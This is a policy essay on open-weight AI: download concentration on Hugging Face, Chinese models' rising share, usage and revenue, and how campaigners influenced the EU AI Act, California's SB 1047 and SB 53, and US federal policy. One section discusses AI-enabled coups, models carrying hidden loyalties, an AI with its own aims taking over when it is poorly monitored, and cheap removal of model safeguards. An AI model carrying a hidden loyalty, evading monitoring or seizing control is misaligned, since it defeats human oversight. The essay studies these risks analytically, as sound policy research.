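### Who makes and downloads open models

Hugging Face keeps the best records of who makes open models and who downloads them. In *The AI Community Building the Future*, Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024) examined 348,181 models on the site. Over 70% had no downloads, while 1% accounted for 99% of all downloads. By 2026 the site had 2.96 million models, and 1.5% of them accounted for 99.2% of downloads, according to news.baeke.info's (2026) summary of Hugging Face's analysis.

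These figures are weak evidence about control, because many uploads are experiments or student exercises that nobody else would need. Osborne and colleagues found the same pattern that researchers had already seen in open source software, where a few projects attract nearly all the activity. Who made the popular models matters more, and the study found that most of these came from a handful of companies.

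Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, followed this over time. Their team included Hugging Face staff and had the site's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day. For most comparisons they also left out models more than a year old, because automatic programs keep fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. One of their measures of concentration was the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use too:

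HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one developer's share of the downloads. The index is 0.25 when four developers have a quarter each, 0.52 when one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, and 1 when a single developer has all the downloads.

Downloads of open-weight models became much less concentrated after 2022, though concentration began to rise again in 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI together once had 40 to 60% of downloads and now have a marginal share. The share held by developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than half, even counting each adapted model as the original developer's. This is the best evidence that open-weight AI has become less dependent on a few American companies.

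Download figures are weaker evidence about the most capable models, because they count a tiny model's download the same as a huge one's. Half of the models people downloaded in 2025 had fewer than about 406 million parameters, while some leading open models had a trillion. Much of the new activity began with Stable Diffusion, for which thousands of people made small add-ons that imitate an artistic style. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, often compressing them to run on ordinary computers, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. These groups influence which models are easy to run, but they depend on other developers to train the models. The figures therefore show that many more people can modify models, but are much weaker evidence about who can train one.

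Hugging Face (2026) reports that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads, but this needs correcting. The figure appears to come from Longpre and colleagues, whose list combines the 200 most downloaded models from each of 265 weeks, for a total of 2,875 models. That is still only about a third of one percent of the models they studied.

### The Chinese share

In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers overtook American ones on Hugging Face for the first time, with 17.1% of downloads compared with 15.8%. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together had 14% of all downloads. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports much higher shares from the same study, 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States, among popular new models. These figures probably credit adapted models to the original developer, since they give individual users only 13.9%, compared with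 33.8% in the first set. Hugging Face puts the Chinese share over a similar period at 41%.

The lower figure is a better guide to who publishes the files that people download. The higher figures are more useful for judging who has the power to decide what goes into a model, because an adapted Qwen model still carries most of Alibaba's choices. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, which is more than the number derived from Google's and Meta's models combined.

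*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for an American government commission on China, describes how wide adoption of open-weight models strengthens their original developers. Adoption helps them improve their models, and better models attract more users. If so, a company can gain power by releasing weights, much as Google did by releasing Android. But a second group of strong developers in a rival country also makes it harder for American companies to dictate terms. Open weights have helped spread influence among countries and companies, which is different from spreading it to the public.

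### Use, revenue and price

Downloads do not show how much people use a model, since one copy may serve a million customers or none. OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many companies' models, publishes how many tokens each model processes. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* describes a 2025 study of this traffic. The study found that closed models had about 70% of it, and that the share of Chinese open models had risen from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30%. These figures cover only OpenRouter's customers, although the article calls them global usage.

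Figures for 2026 show open models gaining share, though the figures are not fully consistent. Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, reports that Chinese models had 61% of tokens in February. In *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), an anonymous compilation of OpenRouter data, closed models led open ones 60 to 40 in March, and open models led by the same margin in mid-June. Most of the leading Chinese models are open, so the February and March figures must count different things. By August, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

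Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter's data but rejected it as a measure of the whole market. The service offers a limited choice of models, and its traffic leans towards those that programmers cannot easily buy elsewhere. Large OpenAI customers usually deal with the company directly, so they don't appear in the figures.

Open models have a much smaller share of revenue than of use. Mozilla's report puts their share of the world's AI revenue at 4%, according to Open Source For You's *Mozilla Challenges Monopolies With Inaugural State of Open Source AI Report*. Low prices explain much of the gap. Earlier research that Longpre and colleagues cite found that closed models accounted for 80% of use and cost about six times as much to run as open ones. Out of 100 equal tasks, customers would then pay for 80 at $6 and 20 at $1, so closed models would earn $480 and open models $20, or 4%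 of the total. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of use, but it is a fair guide to who can pay for the next large training run out of sales.

Falling prices are the clearest sign that more people can use AI. Mozilla calculates that the cheapest model roughly as good as GPT-4 costs a sixtieth of what such a model cost 45 months earlier, a fall of about two-thirds a year. Open weights probably contributed, since hosts compete to sell the same model, but chips and methods also improved, and closed developers cut their prices too. A lower price doesn't give buyers any say over the product.

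Developers need more than permission to use a model well. In a survey for Mozilla, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached working products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and the most common complaint was the cost of computing. Mozilla blames a lack of good tools more than any weakness in the models.

Large companies are also buying the sites that distribute open models. The payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026, and Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face a month later. Neither buyer can take back weights people have already downloaded, but each will be able to influence which models people find first.

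### Dependence and seizure of power

People who want to stop AI from concentrating power fear different things. Commons advocates worry mostly about companies that take shared material, set the terms for everyone else and become impossible to avoid. Mozilla makes a similar argument to businesses and governments, urging them to "be owners, not renters". Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compares closed AI to one company's attempt to control how people reached the web.

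Some safety researchers fear a more sudden danger, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Seizing a country has always required help from many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might not need them. The paper describes three ways this could happen. The head of a government or company could build a workforce of AI systems that obey only that person. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army and civil service then adopt. Or a few people could have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

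Whether open weights would help depends on the danger and on which models developers publish.

| Danger | If developers publish their strongest models | If they publish only weaker ones |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier raises its prices or withdraws a model | Customers can keep the model and run it elsewhere | They can do so for work the weaker model can manage |
| A few firms own most of the chips and clouds | Little changes | Little changes |
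| A leader builds an AI workforce loyal only to him | He no longer needs a developer's cooperation | The same, if the weaker model is good enough |
| Someone hides a loyalty in a model | Outsiders can search for it, though they may not find it | Outsiders cannot examine the model that matters |
| A small group alone has the most capable AI | Others get the model, but perhaps not enough computing to match the group | The group keeps its advantage |

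Open weights protect well against an ordinary supplier that abuses its position, at least for tasks that existing models can do. They protect much less against a coup. If a government and its opponents had the same model, but the government could run a million copies and the opponents ten thousand, the government could still do a hundred times as much surveillance, planning or hacking. Publishing the weights could even help a would-be dictator in a smaller country, because a company that runs a closed model can refuse to serve him.

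A group with exclusive access to the strongest AI would also have no reason to publish it. Mozilla estimates that open models trail the best closed models on the market by about four months, and the gap with unreleased models may be longer because a developer may use a model internally for some time before selling it. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of several months could become more valuable. Zuckerberg's argument that safety comes from a balance of power depends on rivals having roughly equal models, yet Meta keeps its own strongest model closed.

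A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* connected this fear to loss of control. People who used AI to seize a country would have to trust it with great power and could not easily ask others to monitor it, so an AI with its own aims would have a much better chance of taking over. If that is right, researchers who worry mainly about AI escaping human control also have reason to oppose a small group having sole use of it. They still need not favour publishing the weights, because doing so could give terrorists the same AI.

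Davidson and colleagues would rely more on other safeguards. They want developers to train their systems to refuse to help with coups, outside auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and legislatures to have enough expertise to oversee the leading projects. Giving several independent bodies access would break up a monopoly without giving the model to everyone. A supporter of open weights can answer that whoever seizes power would start by cutting off those bodies' access, while nobody can withdraw a published model. Publication has this advantage only if the published model is close to the best and its holders have the machines to run it.

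Advocates of openness can also fairly reply to Widder and colleagues that a policy can be worth having even if it solves only part of a problem, and that customers are better off if they can change hosts. Widder and colleagues do not deny this. They object that companies present partial openness as a substitute for limits on their own power, when public models, competition law and perhaps decentralised training would do more to change who can build AI.

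### Evidence that would decide

The most useful measure would be a yearly count of organisations that train a competitive model from scratch without funding or computing power from a large technology company. If the count rose when developers released more weights and fell when they released fewer, open weights would be spreading control as well as use and modification, which download counts cannot show.

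How users respond when a supplier changes its policy or prices is also evidence of whether open weights give them control. When Meta stopped publishing its best models in 2025, Llama users could have trained a successor together. Qwen's growth suggests that many developers switched to another company's models instead, so they had a choice of suppliers but little control over any of them. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its price for output between 2.3 and 4.6 times, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in an open model's list price. If customers moved to other hosts that sold the same model for less, the weights gave them bargaining power. If they stayed because no other host could run the model as cheaply, control had passed to whoever had the most efficient machines.

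To assess the risk of a coup, investigators would need to know how far the best internal models are ahead of those outsiders can use, and how much of the world's computing power each developer and government controls. Companies would have to disclose both. Researchers could also plant a hidden loyalty in a test model and compare how often outsiders find it with the weights, with the weights and the training data, or with neither. If the weights alone did little to help outsiders find it, the free software movement's demand for training data would matter here too.

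## What open-source campaigns changed in law

Lawmakers have had to write rules for published models without knowing whether open weights help defenders or distribute control. Open source campaigners made specific requests of the European Union, California and the US government. Comparing those requests with the results gives a rough measure of the campaigners' influence.

Companies or officials may have wanted the same thing as campaigners for their own reasons, so a law that matches a campaign's request does not prove that the campaign caused it. The evidence is stronger if the request came first, if the law repeats its unusual wording, or if a decision-maker names the argument that persuaded them. If a law gives campaigners more than they asked for, someone else was probably pushing for it too.

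### The European AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, in 2021. The European Parliament adopted its own version in June 2023 and then had to negotiate a final text with the member states. In July, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future made five requests in a joint paper, which EleutherAI published as *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. According to GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, they feared that the law would treat open source projects like commercial products.

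Parliament's version required developers of foundation models to run a quality management system, measure the resources their training used, and keep documents for ten years. The six organisations pointed out that volunteer projects rarely have staff who know the law, often train on borrowed computers they cannot monitor, and may not last ten years. EleutherAI itself worked for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

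| Request of July 2023 | What the final Act does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Define "AI component" | Gives no formal definition, but its preamble lists what open source components include | Partly met |
| Exempt people who develop components together and publish them | Exempts most open source AI systems, but treats a general-purpose model offered for download as being on the market | Partly met |
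| Create an AI Office that works with open source developers | Creates the office, and an advisory forum that includes civil society | Largely met |
| Let researchers test systems in real conditions | Exempts research before release, but leaves real-world testing out of the exemption | Mostly refused |
| Set basic duties for all foundation models and heavier ones above a threshold | Sets two levels of duty | Met |

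The refusal on testing still matters to researchers. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that scientists who put their models on GitHub or Hugging Face alongside a paper, as many do, may become liable under the Act, even though the Act is meant not to interfere with research.

The exemption for models is narrower than the one for systems. The Act gives developers of general-purpose models, roughly what the joint paper called foundation models, four duties: write technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open source models are exempt from the first two but still need the copyright policy and the data summary.

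Open source developers lose even this relief under the EU AI Act if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took nearly four times that many. Developers of such models must test them as an attacker would, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that open source developers are not exempt from any of these duties.

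The Act also sets a test for what counts as open source. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* quotes it: the licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The test doesn't require developers to publish the training data or instructions for recreating it, so a model can qualify for the exemption and still fail the Open Source Initiative's definition.

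The Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 were stricter about licences. They are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A licence that lacks any of the four rights does not qualify. Nor does one that limits a model to research or non-commercial use, sets a threshold on the number of users, or requires a separate agreement for certain commercial uses. Llama's 700-million-user threshold therefore disqualifies it, and the revenue threshold for Muse Spark Open probably does the same. The Commission thus sided with the open source movement against Meta over licences, but with the companies against the software freedom movement over data. However, a developer whose licence does not qualify only has to write more documentation, so Meta has little reason to change its terms.

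### Who won the exemption

One passage in the Act's preamble comes almost directly from the free software movement. It accepts a licence that lets users "run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve" software, data and models. The GNU Project's definition of free software uses the same six verbs in the same order. The passage also allows licences to require credit, as most Creative Commons licences do, and to require that people pass a model on under the same or similar terms, a condition known as copyleft. The matching verbs strongly suggest that the movement supplied the vocabulary, though a drafter could have copied a standard definition without any campaigner asking.

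Parliament had already proposed an exemption and an AI Office before the joint paper, which praises both. The paper therefore cannot explain why the exemption exists, but earlier campaigning may. The European Union had exempted open source platforms from part of its copyright law in 2019, and by 2023 legislators were writing similar exemptions into bills on cybersecurity and on liability for faulty products, so exempting open source was already something of a habit when they turned to AI.

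The treatment of the models themselves changed after July 2023. Parliament's version had denied the exemption to foundation models, but the final Act gave them part of it. The six organisations had asked for that change, but so had far more powerful governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France wanted to protect Mistral, which published its models' weights and had a former French digital minister, Cédric O, as an adviser. The final text lies between Parliament's position and that of the three governments.

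In the joint paper, EleutherAI and its co-signatories had accepted that every foundation model on the market should come with technical documentation and a risk assessment. The Act excuses open source models from that documentation and requires a risk assessment only above the threshold. Companies that publish weights therefore got more than the campaigners had requested, which suggests that the companies and the governments behind them influenced the outcome.

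The threshold also has at least two possible origins. The six organisations wanted one so that small projects could avoid heavy duties, while safety campaigners wanted strict duties for the most capable models. A rule with two levels satisfied both, so it's unclear from the text of the Act whose argument counted for more. Drafts from the negotiations in late 2023 might show this if there is a record of who proposed each change.

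### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm was among its sponsors. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and Wiener later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. No open-weight model then available was that large. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

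Two duties especially alarmed developers of open models. A developer had to be able to shut its model down completely, which is impossible once other people have copies, and it remained responsible for copies that others had modified.

Wiener amended both. The shutdown duty came to cover only copies that the developer controlled. Another firm would become responsible for a modified copy only if it spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning and used enough computing power to meet a second test in the bill. If a company spent $150 million on a model and published the weights, and a criminal then spent $1,000 removing the safeguards, the copy would still count as a version of the company's model.

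The second case mattered most because removing safeguards costs little money. Supporters of the bill answered that the company would be liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care. A company that had tried the same attack before release and found nothing dangerous would have a good defence. They also thought only the original developer had the money and knowledge to look for such dangers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, backed the bill on safety grounds. Opponents replied that no developer can foresee everything strangers will do with a model, and that a cautious company's lawyers would advise it not to publish. The bill did not ban open weights, but it would have made publishing a very capable model riskier than selling access to it.

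Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face sent joint comments raising concerns about the bill, and Meta, Google, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. In August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that a "kill switch" would devastate open source because programmers would not build on code that someone might delete. By then the bill had been amended so that the shutdown duty no longer covered other people's copies, so her objection applied more to the original version.

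Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it didn't account for whether a system was used in risky settings. He did not rely on the case for open source. Open source campaigners would hardly have welcomed extending the bill to smaller models, since it would then have covered far more of them.

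Twelve days earlier, Newsom had said at a technology conference that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". This is the best evidence in any of these cases that the campaigners' argument reached the decision-maker, but it does not show that the argument was decisive. Large companies had lobbied him, Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress had opposed the bill, and he noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. With several reasons to veto the bill, he might have chosen the one that would appeal most to his audience.

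The amendments are clearer evidence of the campaigns' influence than the veto. The changes to the rules on shutdown and modified copies addressed open developers' complaints, and Wiener presented them as a response to open source concerns. Other changes, such as dropping a proposed new regulator and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm occurred, followed requests from Anthropic, which publishes no weights. Because the groups asked for and got different changes, the amended bill is fairly good evidence of each group's influence.

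### How SB 53 differs

Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to recommend another approach. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, and in September Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener had also written.

| | SB 1047, as passed and vetoed | SB 53, now law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
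| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Not forbidden; the developer must publish its safety framework and a report on the model |
| Copies modified by others | Usually the original developer's responsibility | No special duty |
| Outside audits | Yearly | Not required |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Required | Required |
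| Largest penalty | A share of the cost of training | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 leaves out both duties that had worried open developers. It requires large developers to explain how they protect their "unreleased" weights from theft, which implies that they may release others. Its revenue threshold exempts universities and volunteer groups from the heaviest duties, much as the six organisations had asked in Europe.

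Open source campaigners share credit for this result with companies that sell closed models, which had disliked liability and compulsory audits just as much. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Safety advocates also got their first American law on catastrophic risk from advanced models, which protects employees who report dangers. A shutdown requirement remains possible, since the panel Newsom appointed in September 2026 is to consider a kill switch.

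### Federal support for open models

The Biden administration's consultation ended in July 2024 with a decision to monitor open weights but not restrict them for now. A year later, President Trump's AI Action Plan told the government to encourage them. RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* calls this a shift in American strategy and notes that China's plan also promotes open models.

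The plan gives reasons that companies had already given: independence from a single supplier, control of sensitive data, and academic research. It proposes cheaper access to computing for start-ups and scientists, and it lets developers choose between open and closed release. But it also calls for leading open models "founded on American values", because the models the world adopts may become global standards.

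Campaigners had made the practical arguments for years, so those arguments alone cannot explain why policy changed between 2024 and 2025. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that a Chinese laboratory could publish a model close to the best American ones, and a new administration took office with technology investors such as David Sacks among its advisers. Competition with China is the most likely reason the plan supported open models so strongly. Companies and campaigners supplied arguments that officials could use once they wanted to support openness.

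The limits of that support showed the same summer. *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (凤凰网科技, 2026), citing Axios, reports that the Commerce Department circulated a draft rule in mid-2025 that would have used its supply-chain powers to restrict Chinese open models. The department also considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence for certain dealings with them. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' safety and accepted liability for accidents. Officials who feared that too much regulation would hold back innovation blocked these plans, and some of those officials have since left.

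### Kimi K3 and the start-ups' letter

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat every rival in a blind test of web coding, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Moonshot published the weights eleven days later. The release revived the old plans, but the discussion had already begun. The day before the release, Albergotti (2026), in *Washington confronts China's open-source models*, had described weeks of rumours that the White House would act on Chinese open models.

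No official published a proposal. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes a mix of pressure on companies, limits on government purchases and security warnings that would discourage Americans from using Chinese models without banning them. OODA Loop's *China’s ‘AI for All’ Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction foreign models built on stolen American technology, and compared using them to using counterfeit goods. A White House official accused Moonshot of distilling American models and using banned Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan (2026) in *White House*.

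On 22 July a new lobbying group, the Little Tech Association, sent the president a letter from 179 start-ups and other firms, two days before the larger companies published theirs. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) lists the investor Y Combinator and the email provider Proton among the signatories. They argued that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would not stop the models from spreading abroad and would only weaken American firms. *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports their claim that almost half of the start-ups surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open weights. One member predicted that a ban would put hundreds of companies out of business at once and leave the rest paying Anthropic.

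The letter asked for targeted safeguards instead of a ban, and for strong American open models. These requests had more to do with the start-ups' costs than with the four freedoms. Still, the free software movement had warned for decades about the start-ups' situation, in which someone else could take away the tools they worked with. Moonshot could not take back weights they had already downloaded, but their own government could still ban their use.

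No ban followed. On 4 August officials told companies how they would carry out a June order on testing advanced AI. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that only closed models with leading hacking abilities would go through voluntary government tests before release. 观察者网 (2026), citing Bloomberg in *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试*, reported that the exemption also covered Chinese open models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, confirmed that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

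观察者网's *白宫被警告：若封禁中国模型，硅谷百家企业瞬间完蛋* (2026) retells a Politico report that senior officials discussed Chinese models on the evening of 20 July, two days before the start-ups' letter. Anonymous sources said nobody had seriously considered a complete ban. If they were right, a ban was already unlikely, and the start-ups deserve less credit than the order of events suggests. The start-ups may still have discouraged milder measures, and officials who had dropped a plan for a ban would have had reason to play it down.

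The exemption from testing is harder to explain without industry pressure. Dario Amodei had wanted compulsory tests for open and closed models alike, and nearly the whole American technology industry opposed him. The government also had a practical reason to leave out Chinese models, because a voluntary programme cannot make a laboratory in Beijing hand anything over. It exempted American open models because officials wanted more of them to help the country compete. Safety concerns plainly counted for less, since the government chose to test for hacking ability but exempted releases that nobody can withdraw. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 later that month.

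Official support for open weights also had limits. In August the White House listed 15 technologies critical to national security, and open-weight AI was not among them (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

### The House report

The restrictions returned in another form on 20 November 2026, when Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published a report on American companies that use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) dates the inquiry to April, so Kimi K3 did not prompt it.

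The chairs studied three companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States. One version helps handle about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Advocates of open weights recommend this kind of use.

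The chairs see it as the start of dependence. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to Huawei network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later created a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model may be harder to remove, because people can rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because Huawei could update its equipment from abroad, whereas Alibaba cannot change a copy of Qwen that Airbnb already has. A hidden fault might still be in the weights from the beginning.

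The chairs also complain that new Chinese licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open has the same requirement, so the complaint is an argument for licences that meet the Open Source Definition, wherever the model comes from.

The chairs' recommendations borrow from several sides of the debate. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an American open-weight programme, which signatories of the July letters had also wanted, and systematic tests of Chinese models, which resemble what safety researchers request. The chairs would also require a list of the AI components in a product and bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Smalley does not describe a general ban on the models.

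The report also makes a safety argument, warning that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model for a few thousand dollars of computing. The same would be true of an equally capable American model, yet the chairs want the government to help build American open models. Their proposals make more sense as a way to compete with China than as a policy on dangerous model weights. They bind nobody unless Congress or a federal agency adopts them.
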